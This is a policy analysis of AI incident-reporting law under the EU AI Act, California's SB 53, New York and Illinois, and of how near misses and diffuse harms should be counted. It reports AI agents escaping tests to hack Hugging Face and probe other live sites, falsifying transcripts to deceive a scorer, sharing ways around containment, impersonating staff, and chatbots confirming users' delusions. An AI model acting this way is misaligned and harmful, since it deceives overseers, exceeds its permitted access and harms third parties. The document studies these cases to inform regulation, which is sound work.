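Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

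Under this definition, an incident is reportable only if harm has already happened, so a hazard or near miss does not qualify, however alarming it is. If a chatbot advises a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen, its maker clearly has to report the incident if the patient follows the advice and dies of a stomach bleed, but not if a pharmacist refuses to sell the patient the ibuprofen.

With fundamental rights, the breach itself is the harm. Recruitment software that rejects women because they are women can break discrimination law even if they all soon find better jobs.

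The Act leaves many of the definition's terms undefined or loosely described, and companies have criticised it for this, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It sets no sum of money at which harm to property becomes serious. "Irreversible" is also an odd condition for infrastructure, since engineers can eventually repair most of it. A strict reading would exclude a day-long power cut that ended with the grid fully restored, although the incident would qualify under the first heading if people died during it.

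### Which EU duties apply in late 2026

The Act uses this definition for two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of *high-risk systems* to report to the authorities of the member state where the incident occurred. These systems include software used in fields such as hiring, credit and education, and some safety components of other products. Article 55 requires providers of *general-purpose models with systemic risk* to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. These are the most capable models, which could do harm on a very large scale.

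Article 73 of the EU AI Act sets deadlines for reports, but Article 55 requires a report only "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models specifies the number of days for Article 55. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to help show that they comply with the Act.

| Type of event | Article 73: high-risk systems | Code of Practice: most capable models |
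|---|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | Not listed separately |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are the latest permitted. Under Article 73, a provider has to report as soon as it establishes a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and it can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Under the Code, a developer also updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

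The medicines chatbot shows how easily a case can fall outside the expected rule. If EU law treats the chatbot as a medical device, its maker must report a fatal bleed under the older rules for medical devices. Article 73 then requires the maker to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so it doesn't have to report the same death twice.

In 2025, the European Commission expected Article 73 to apply from August 2026 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The EU has since postponed major duties for high-risk systems. For example, the requirement that certain organisations assess how such a system could affect fundamental rights before they use it now starts on 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the other rules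 for those systems apply.

The Commission took comments on the draft guidance until 7 November 2025, and its consultation page has only that draft. The guidance's account of indirect causes and reasonable likelihood is therefore best treated as the Commission's proposed reading of the Act.

The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. A developer that breaks the rules for general-purpose models risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

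### California's four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It requires them to report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

- **Theft or tampering:** somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
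- **Catastrophe:** harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
- **Loss of control:** the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

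The clauses on theft, catastrophe and loss of control all apply only after harm has occurred. If a criminal gang steals the weights of a highly dangerous model, the developer has no duty to report it under the theft clause until somebody is hurt. By then the gang may have had the model for months, and nobody can take it back. Waiting makes little sense here, because an early warning would give other developers and the police time to prepare.

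Only the deception clause covers a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, and it applies only when the behaviour occurs "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". If testers build a scenario to find out whether a model will lie in order to switch off its monitor, and it does, the developer does not have to report it to the state. But the developer may have to file a report if the same model lies to get around monitoring while writing code for the company's engineers.

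The exception is sensible, since a developer that had to report every test in which a model deceived it would have a reason to run fewer of them. But it covers only tests designed to bring out deception, and it does not apply to the other three clauses. If a model escaped from any test and killed someone, the developer would still have to report the death.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents, not to hazards in general.

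The public may learn little from these reports, because SB 53 exempts them from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Members of the public can also submit reports, which gives the state a second source if a developer decides that an event does not qualify.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, defined *critical harm* as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Companies had to report critical harm, as well as certain lesser events that gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of it. These events included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape or theft of its weights, and a critical failure of technical controls.

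New York later replaced its original thresholds with California's definition, which made compliance easier for companies that operate in both states. The change lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to more than 50, but it also removed most of the grounds for requiring an early report. Under the original text, the theft of a model's weights could be reportable before anyone was injured.

Illinois took the same approach. According to Fischer and Presta, both states' laws use essentially California's definition, with a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The shorter deadline helps only if an event meets the definition, and they think none of the 2026 breakouts has clearly done so.

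### The Hugging Face attack under each definition

The table applies each definition to the July attack, in which OpenAI's agents copied credentials, internal data and private code.

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Does the attack fit? |
|---|---|---|
| **EU:** death or serious harm to health | Yes | No |
| **EU:** disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | No sign of a serious and irreversible disruption |
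| **EU:** breach of fundamental-rights duties | Yes, but the breach is the harm | Not on the known facts; stolen personal data could change this |
| **EU:** serious harm to property | Yes | Arguable: Hugging Face had to rebuild machines |
| **EU Code of Practice:** serious cybersecurity breach | A breach, but no injury | Yes |
| **California:** theft or tampering | Yes, death or injury | No |
| **California:** catastrophe | Yes, on a very large scale | No |
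| **California:** loss of control | Yes, death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| **California:** deception | No | Arguable |
| **New York and Illinois** | As in California | As in California, but neither law was in force |
| **New York's original bill** | No, if the event showed increased risk | Probably |

Whether an incident counts as a catastrophe under California's law depends heavily on its scale. The law lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as one type of qualifying event, which fairly describes what the agents did. But they injured nobody, and there is no sign that the damage came near $1 billion.

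It is harder to tell whether the deception clause applies. The agents improvised a message system and falsified some of their transcripts. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exception for tests of deception probably doesn't apply. But the agents falsified the transcripts to deceive the scorer, and it is doubtful whether cheating on a test subverts a developer's "monitoring". The behaviour must also have demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" is some evidence that it did.

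California officials concluded that the attack did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI. That conclusion is defensible but not obvious from the wording of the deception clause.

Several people who helped shape the law now want to change it. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls the gap a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). His earlier bill, SB 1047, had a broader definition, much like New York's original one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang,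 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

### Whether EU law covered the attack

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, but a company can report an event without being obliged to. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that this attack was reportable under the Act and that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta doubt that the attack was reportable, because it did not obviously cause any of the four harms.

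The disagreement is mainly about how much weight to give documents other than the Act. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the events to report. OpenAI traced the attack to its own models on 20 July, so under the Code's five-day limit the report was due by 25 July. The Commission's guidelines also include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. But as Fischer and Presta point out, those guidelines are not binding, and a voluntary code cannot add a fifth harm to the four listed in the Act. A developer that had not signed the Code could argue that a break-in counts as a serious incident only if it leads to one of those four harms.

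On the wording of the Act alone, the best argument for a duty to report is that the incident caused serious harm to property. A company that has to rebuild compromised machines, as Hugging Face did, has suffered a real loss. But the facts could easily be different next time. If agents entered a company's systems and read confidential files but left everything intact, serious harm to property would be much harder to find, even though the agents might be just as dangerous. Bastians and Herbosch therefore have good reason to worry about later cases, whatever the right answer is for this one.

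Some lawyers think that the Act did not apply at all, because the attack began in a test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks, and raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told the broadcaster that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company has put an escaped agent into service.

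An unnamed Commission official replied that the EU would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once a model had escaped and affected the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, adds that the Hugging Face attack affected customers in the EU and that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

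The comparison works well as a policy argument, because laboratories are exempt on the grounds that their experiments stay inside, but it is weaker as a reading of the statute. Under Article 2(8), the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but in the Act that phrase refers to planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI planned this one. Scannell's position is therefore closer to the literal text. The Commission's position fits the purpose of the rules for the most capable models, and the Code calls for developers to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. A court would probably have to settle the matter.

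The AI Office can also require a developer to provide information. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a company can be fined if it does not respond or if its answers are incomplete or misleading. If the answers are not enough, the Office can demand access to the model and evaluate it. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request is "finable on its own".

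The Commission sent its first information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. Uuk reports that in November it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission has not announced that either company broke the law, but the AI Office could learn from the answers about incidents that no company had thought it necessary to report.

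### The German wiki

In May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents were also active on DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Thousands of them left about 18,000 messages there, exchanging answers to test questions and sharing ways around the restrictions meant to contain them. AFP reported these figures in Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), citing research released on 4 September.

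On 7 September the Commission's digital spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters, "We have indeed received an incident report." The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026), which draws on the Belgian news agency Belga, says the report came from OpenAI. But on 18 September Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident.

The filing is probable but not certain. The agencies' version is better supported because it relies on a named official, Regnier, who was answering questions about the wiki. But the quotes from him do not show which incident the report covered. He may have meant OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack, or Euractiv may have learned of a correction.

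If OpenAI did file a report, it is hard to see which of the four harms it had in mind. Hennis (2026) goes through them in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and no published account points to a breach of fundamental-rights duties. Filling a dormant wiki with messages falls well short of serious harm to property. Even the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches fits poorly, because anyone can edit the site.

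The Commission has not said when the report arrived or which article OpenAI filed it under. Hennis suggests that a company might report more than it has to because, under the Code, a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it less risky to report a doubtful case. OpenAI had also just acknowledged that it needed to disclose more, and a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad.

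In May, OpenAI's agents also targeted RubyGems, a public library of software. Independent researchers alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to collect public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident. Attempted hacking sounds more serious than messages on a wiki, so if OpenAI reported the wiki incident but not the RubyGems one, its standard for reporting is unclear.

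California's deception clause might fit the wiki incident better than the EU's list, since the agents were helping one another get around OpenAI's controls. The incident matters because of what it revealed about the agents, which a test based on harm to the wiki cannot measure.

### Where to set the threshold

A high threshold has advantages. Regulators have limited staff, and a serious report can get lost among hundreds of trivial ones. Companies also need to know when a duty that carries penalties has begun. "More than 50 deaths or serious injuries" is much clearer than "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk, which engineers could reasonably disagree about. Filing a report can also create legal trouble for a company, even if the company admits nothing in it. A nonprofit has already sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face attack, and a company in that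 position may prefer to write down as little as possible.

The main argument for a low threshold is that companies should start reporting incidents before a catastrophe happens. Reporting them quickly also lets other companies check their own tests, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement.

Voluntary disclosure has been too slow and too patchy to replace a legal duty. Fischer and Presta describe how an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took a month to tell the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and accepted that it should have shared its early findings before finishing its investigation.

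Anthropic handled a smaller episode better. A model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form found the real one online when the practice version failed to load. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two periods in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the State Department processed none of them and that Anthropic informed the government itself. The episode caused almost no harm, and no statute described here would clearly have required a report. It is still well worth knowing about because it showed that a model could leave a test and act on a live government website without anyone intending it, and a similar failure could involve a bank transfer.

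The White House has since moved towards a lower threshold. In October its new AI task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. But the declaration is not a statute, and the practices that three federal agencies published the same month are voluntary.

How many trivial reports regulators would receive depends heavily on what triggers the duty to report. If developers had to report every attempt by a model to break a rule inside a closed test, regulators would be overwhelmed, because many tests are built to provoke such attempts. Unauthorised actions on outside systems are far rarer, judging by the figures that Irregular and Anthropic gave for their own tests. Even if several companies each reported a few dozen of these actions a year, a small office could read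 all the reports.

A workable law could have two levels of reporting. A developer would have to send a short, confidential notice within a few days whenever its model acted without permission on somebody else's system, even if it did no damage. The developer would have to file a full report, and perhaps undergo an outside investigation, only if the harm was serious or the behaviour showed a significant new danger. The theft of a frontier model's weights should count as such a danger from the day the developer discovers it.

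GovAI recommends going further by making near misses reportable, along with incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It would also require independent investigations of the most serious cases and specify which data developers must keep. To encourage early and candid reports, it proposes trying *safe harbours*, which give a company some legal protection for what it discloses. That protection would need limits so that a company could not escape liability for an attack by reporting it. But a company that reports an incident within three days should not be worse off than a competitor that hides a similar one for months.

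## Near misses

If regulators made near misses reportable, as GovAI recommends, they would need a rule for recognising them. Near misses are harder to recognise than injuries, because almost any event that ended safely could have ended badly if enough details had been different. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a fairly detailed rule, which depends on what prevented the harm.

### What prevented the harm

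Atherton and McGregor set two conditions for a near miss in the AIID's handbook. The AI system must have helped create a chain of events that "could readily have produced harm", and something independent of the system must have prevented that harm. A built-in safeguard that works as designed does not count as independent.

One example is a robot that starts to behave dangerously. If a nearby worker cuts the power, the event is a near miss, because the system had failed and only outside intervention prevented an injury. If the robot detects the abnormal movement and shuts itself down, the event usually isn't a near miss, even if the movement was the same, because its designers had foreseen the fault and dealt with it.

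In another example, criminals use a cloned voice to trick someone into sending money, but a bank employee intervenes just before the transfer. This is a near miss because the employee has no connection to the cloning software. Editors still need a source that documents both the scam and the intervention.

A failed cyberattack can also be a near miss if a real target was in credible danger and an outside intervention, a failed step or some independent circumstance prevented the harm. But the handbook warns editors not to treat "every blocked probe" as a near miss. A company's firewall is independent of an attacker's AI, so each of the thousands of attempts it blocks would count if harm did not also have to be close.

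It can be difficult to judge whether a near miss has already become an actual harm. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test from October 2026 in which Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers, which did not exist, on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. They impersonated Epoch's staff and tried an SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a website's input. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they twice got back to the real one.

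Nobody was harmed. This was a near miss if Epoch's site had a weakness that the agents narrowly failed to find, but it was closer to a blocked probe if the site would have rejected any such command.

### When the safeguard is another AI model

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its customers' databases. The agent issues a command to delete a live database, but a separate model that the company runs to check the agent's actions blocks the command. No customer loses any data.

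Under the AIID's rule, this event is usually not a near miss. The AIID defines an AI system broadly, and the definition can include interfaces, human operators and an organisation's working procedures as well as the model. The company installed the monitor to catch commands like this one, so the monitor is better understood as part of the system, and it worked as designed. The event could arguably still be called a near miss, because the agent had done everything needed to cause the loss and a different model stopped it.

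The same broad definition causes trouble for the robot example. If the worker who cuts the power is assigned to watch the robot and press the emergency stop, the worker is arguably part of the system too. A better test is whether the company had planned this protection against this kind of failure and could rely on it next time. A trained operator at the emergency stop and the monitor both pass that test, but an electrician who happens to be walking past doesn't, nor does an engineer at the AI company who notices the deletion command while looking into something else. The engineer's intervention would make the event a near miss, even though the agent belongs to the engineer's own company.

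AI monitors are much less dependable than a mechanical cut-off. If tests show that the monitor misses four in ten dangerous commands, the customers' data survived partly by luck. A monitor can also share the weaknesses of the model it watches. One at Anthropic would have accepted Mythos 5's belief that everything was simulated. The AIID can reasonably leave out commands that a monitor blocks, but the developer should record all of them, because each is evidence of what the agent will try to do.

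### Who counts near misses

| Body or rule | Is a near miss an incident? | What a near miss leads to |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Yes | A public incident record |
| OECD | No, it is a hazard | A hazard entry, if the news monitor picks it up |
| EU AI Act | No | No duty to report |
| EU Code of Practice | No, it is a separate category | A possible reassessment by the developer |

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers the most capable models, defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". This applies regardless of what prevented the harm, so if a monitor stops an agent from shutting down a power grid, the event is a near miss even though the safeguard worked. But the harm avoided must be serious, so the pharmacist saving a patient from a nosebleed would not count.

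Developers that have signed the Code must consider near misses when they identify a model's risks. If near misses suggest that those risks are no longer acceptable, the developer must reassess its safety framework. It may also have to repeat its full risk assessment and update its *Model Report*, where it explains to the AI Office why the model's risks are acceptable. A near miss involving another company's similar model can trigger the same reviews.

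The AI Office can learn about a near miss indirectly, through an updated Model Report. The developer must give the Office the updated report within five business days of approving it, with an explanation of what changed and why. But the developer decides whether a near miss is important enough to require an update, and under the Code it only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time".

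The Code directly calls for near-miss data only in reports on serious incidents, where the developer includes any near misses that seem connected. The regulator may therefore not receive the details of these warnings until after the harm has happened.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) states that no binding AI framework required companies to report near misses as of April 2026. However, SB 53's clause on deceptive models can apply before anyone is hurt.

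### How other fields report events without harm

Gomez and colleagues note that the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, requires near misses to be investigated under a no-blame principle. Investigators try to find out what went wrong so that others can prevent it, not to decide whom to punish.

The United States also has a voluntary scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million reports since 1975. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* attributes its success largely to trust. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the scheme and removes identifying details from the reports. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. It also involved the industry early in the design.

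A neutral operator is not enough. NASA runs a similar scheme for American railways, but only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective.

AI lacks several of aviation's advantages. Developers compete over the same technical details that a useful report would contain. Labour unions help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes but barely exist in the AI industry. Anonymity would also be harder to protect, because competitors could often guess who had sent a report even with the name removed. The chairs who led the drafting of the EU's safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

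Basel II, a set of international banking standards, treats near misses as data for managing operational risk, the risk of loss from things like failed procedures, mistakes and fraud. If a clerk types an extra zero into a payment and a colleague notices before the money leaves, the bank can record how much it nearly lost. This is useful even if the colleague's check was routine, because such records show how often clerks make the mistake.

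This works because banks sort events into agreed categories and can measure most of them in money. Banks must also hold capital against operational risk, which gives them a financial reason to understand it. AI developers have no agreed categories and often no common unit for measuring severity. A company could put a price on a deleted database, but it would struggle to price a conversation in which a model almost helped somebody make a pathogen.

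The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require countries to report even a single case of certain diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new forms of influenza that spread among people. A person with smallpox has already suffered harm, so this is not strictly a rule about near misses, but it requires a warning while the harm is still tiny compared with what could follow. The rule is workable because the list is short, laboratories can confirm the diseases, and a false alarm does far less damage than a missed epidemic.

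Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list for AI: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; theft of a model's weights; and a developer's loss of control. They argue that early escalation makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the harm it leads to.

The theft of a highly dangerous model's weights fits these conditions well. The developer may discover the theft but cannot see what the thieves do next. Theft is also a fairly definite event, like a confirmed case of smallpox. The other two items would need clearer tests to work as automatic triggers. Help with a weapon ranges from textbook chemistry to expert guidance, and people still disagree about whether OpenAI lost control of its agents in July.

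### Whether near misses are worth collecting

Near misses are valuable mainly because they are common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. A hospital that studied only major injuries would ignore more than 99% of its reported incidents and learn nothing until a patient was badly hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

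One objection is that nobody agrees where a near miss begins. The power-grid case counts under the Code but probably not under the AIID's rule, and companies could exploit any vagueness. Similarly, when some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, companies failed to report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The definition of a near miss should therefore be carefully written and include worked examples. Borderline cases also matter less if companies face no penalty for reporting them.

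A broad definition could bring in more reports than anyone can read. At 300 near misses per incident, the AIID's 1,460 incidents would imply about 438,000. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the ratio comes from medicine and the AIID already includes some near misses. Aviation's voluntary reporting scheme has handled roughly 40,000 reports a year on average, so a large volume is manageable with enough staff. But AI monitors can produce alerts much faster than pilots write reports, and Sidhu and colleagues warn that checking the alerts already takes considerable human effort.

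Developers could apply the AIID's independence rule by reporting totals for dangerous actions that their planned safeguards blocked, and describing individually only the events that got past those safeguards and ended safely by luck. They would also need a way for staff and users to report incidents that automated monitors miss. People, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in one study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues.

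Companies also worry, with some reason, about legal exposure. If a fault that caused a near miss later injures somebody, the company's own report proves it knew about the fault. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from an AI policy think tank, recommends safe harbours from liability, as GovAI does. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

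The legal risk may also be smaller than companies fear. Fischer and Presta note that the main US computer crime law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acted by itself, although OpenAI already faces a suit under California's own law.

Most near-miss schemes in other industries are voluntary, but a voluntary scheme for AI could easily fail as the railways' did, because each developer would gain from its competitors' reports even if it sent none itself. A reasonable compromise would be to require reports but send them to a body that cannot punish anyone for what they reveal. A regulator could still penalise a company that hid a near miss.

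The hardest objection to answer is that frequent minor events may be weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Some research suggests that reducing near misses can also reduce harmful events, but this is most plausible when both have the same cause. If pharmacists keep catching a chatbot's bad advice, their reports are good evidence about the risk of bleeding but not about the risk that somebody will steal a model's weights. A fall in minor errors could even make a developer overconfident about avoiding a catastrophe with a different cause.

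Near misses are more useful when they happen in the same way the disaster would. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, staff saw an agent reach the internet in May and found that agents had taken over internal software. In each case, the agents got around the limits of their test. This one example, chosen in hindsight, doesn't show how often such warnings come before serious harm. To find that out, researchers would need a collection that also includes warnings that no serious harm followed.

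## Harm that is widespread, gradual or discovered late

AI systems can cause harm without any single event that somebody could report. Most reporting rules are written for an event with a date and identifiable victims, so they can miss many small harms that are grave only in total, such as the sexualised pictures of other people that users made in early 2026 with Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. They can also miss a *standing condition*, which is continuing harm across a large population with no clear start or end, and harm that a system causes from its first day of use but that nobody recognises for years, as happened with a Dutch algorithm for detecting student-grant fraud.

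### Many small harms: the Grok images

From late December 2025, X users increasingly asked Grok to alter photos other people had posted. On New Year's Day, a 23-year-old student found that two strangers had used it on a picture of her and her boyfriend in a bar. One had Grok remove the boyfriend and put her in a bikini, and the other had it replace the bikini with dental floss. She reported the images to X and got no reply, according to The Star's *Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg.

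The same story reports the first careful count, by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh, who examined the images that Grok's account posted over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January. About 6,700 images an hour were sexually suggestive or removed someone's clothing, while the other five leading websites for such images averaged 79 an hour. The New York Times (2026) later found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women among the 4.4 million images that Grok made in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

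Gomez and colleagues describe 6,700 an hour as the peak, but it was Oh's average for one day. That day may not have been the worst, since the two longer counts average about 8,300 and 11,400 an hour. The three counts used different definitions, so they are hard to compare exactly.

The Center took a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had made, judged 65% of the sample to be sexualised, and scaled up to reach its figure of 3 million. Its estimate that 23,000 images showed children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could have made it a fifth too high or too low. The Center did not assess consent, as Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes, and some of the people in the images probably agreed to them or do not exist. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026)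 nevertheless describes all 3 million as non-consensual.

Even so, these counts come close to measuring harm itself. A public, sexualised picture of a real person who did not agree to it violates that person's rights and dignity, whatever happens next. The counts overstate the number of such pictures by an unknown amount, and they don't give the number of victims, because one woman can appear in hundreds of pictures.

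### Continuing harm: chatbots and distressed users

Harm is harder to measure when a chatbot gradually makes somebody's delusions worse than when it involves images, which researchers can at least count. There may be no single message that did the damage, and the user may never connect their worsening delusions to the chatbot.

The best-known figures on this subject come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many users show signs of trouble in a given week. The user counts below assume 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's total at the time.

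| Sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show more than one sign, so the rows overlap and cannot be added together. They are also easy to mix up. Gomez and colleagues give about 500,000 users for psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts combined, but the 0.07% figure covers only psychosis and mania.

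All three shares are warning signs. Many people would have psychosis or suicidal thoughts even if ChatGPT did not exist, and some of them may be better off for having talked to it. The chatbot causes harm only if it leaves somebody worse off, as the families suing over suicides allege in particular cases.

Rare signs are also hard to detect accurately. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector is right 99% of the time. It would find 693 of them but also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, almost 10,000 people. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives, but it did not publish an error rate with its estimates.

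A better measure of harm would be how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. It did not give the remaining rate, so the number of people who still received a bad answer is unknown.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) came somewhat closer to measuring harm. They used Claude models to screen and rate 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They were looking for *disempowerment*, in which a chatbot moves someone towards false beliefs, value judgements that are not really their own, or actions that conflict with their values.

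About one in 1,300 conversations with Claude (0.076%) had severe potential to leave the user with false beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion. Anthropic puts the rate of severe potential at about one in 2,100 for distorted value judgements and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for false beliefs, assuming its users and answers resemble Claude's.

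These rates also describe a warning sign, because a conversation can have the potential to mislead someone without actually misleading them. Sharma and colleagues therefore searched separately for signs of actual effects, such as a user sending a message Claude had drafted and then expressing regret with words like "it wasn't me". They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (roughly 720 in their sample) and signs of distorted actions in 0.018% (roughly 270).

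They consider these rates a likely minimum, since few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice ruined a relationship. But Anthropic calls the signs "reasonable evidence (but not confirmation)", and a model that misclassifies even a few conversations in ten thousand could inflate such small rates. The study is evidence that some users are harmed every week, but it doesn't establish how many.

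User feedback would not reveal the problem, because people rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. Even people who had apparently acted on false beliefs still liked the conversations that had encouraged those beliefs.

Gomez and colleagues insist that standing conditions are already harms, not just hazards. The published figures on chatbots only partly support this. Anthropic's study contains some evidence of harm, but OpenAI's percentages mostly describe people at risk.

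### Harm discovered late: the Dutch student grants

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a grant to students who live away from home. It used an algorithm to decide whom to check for false claims. Students got a higher risk score if they were young, lived close to their parents or were in vocational education. Students with a non-European background scored higher on these criteria, so DUO checked them more often, even though ethnicity was not one of the criteria.

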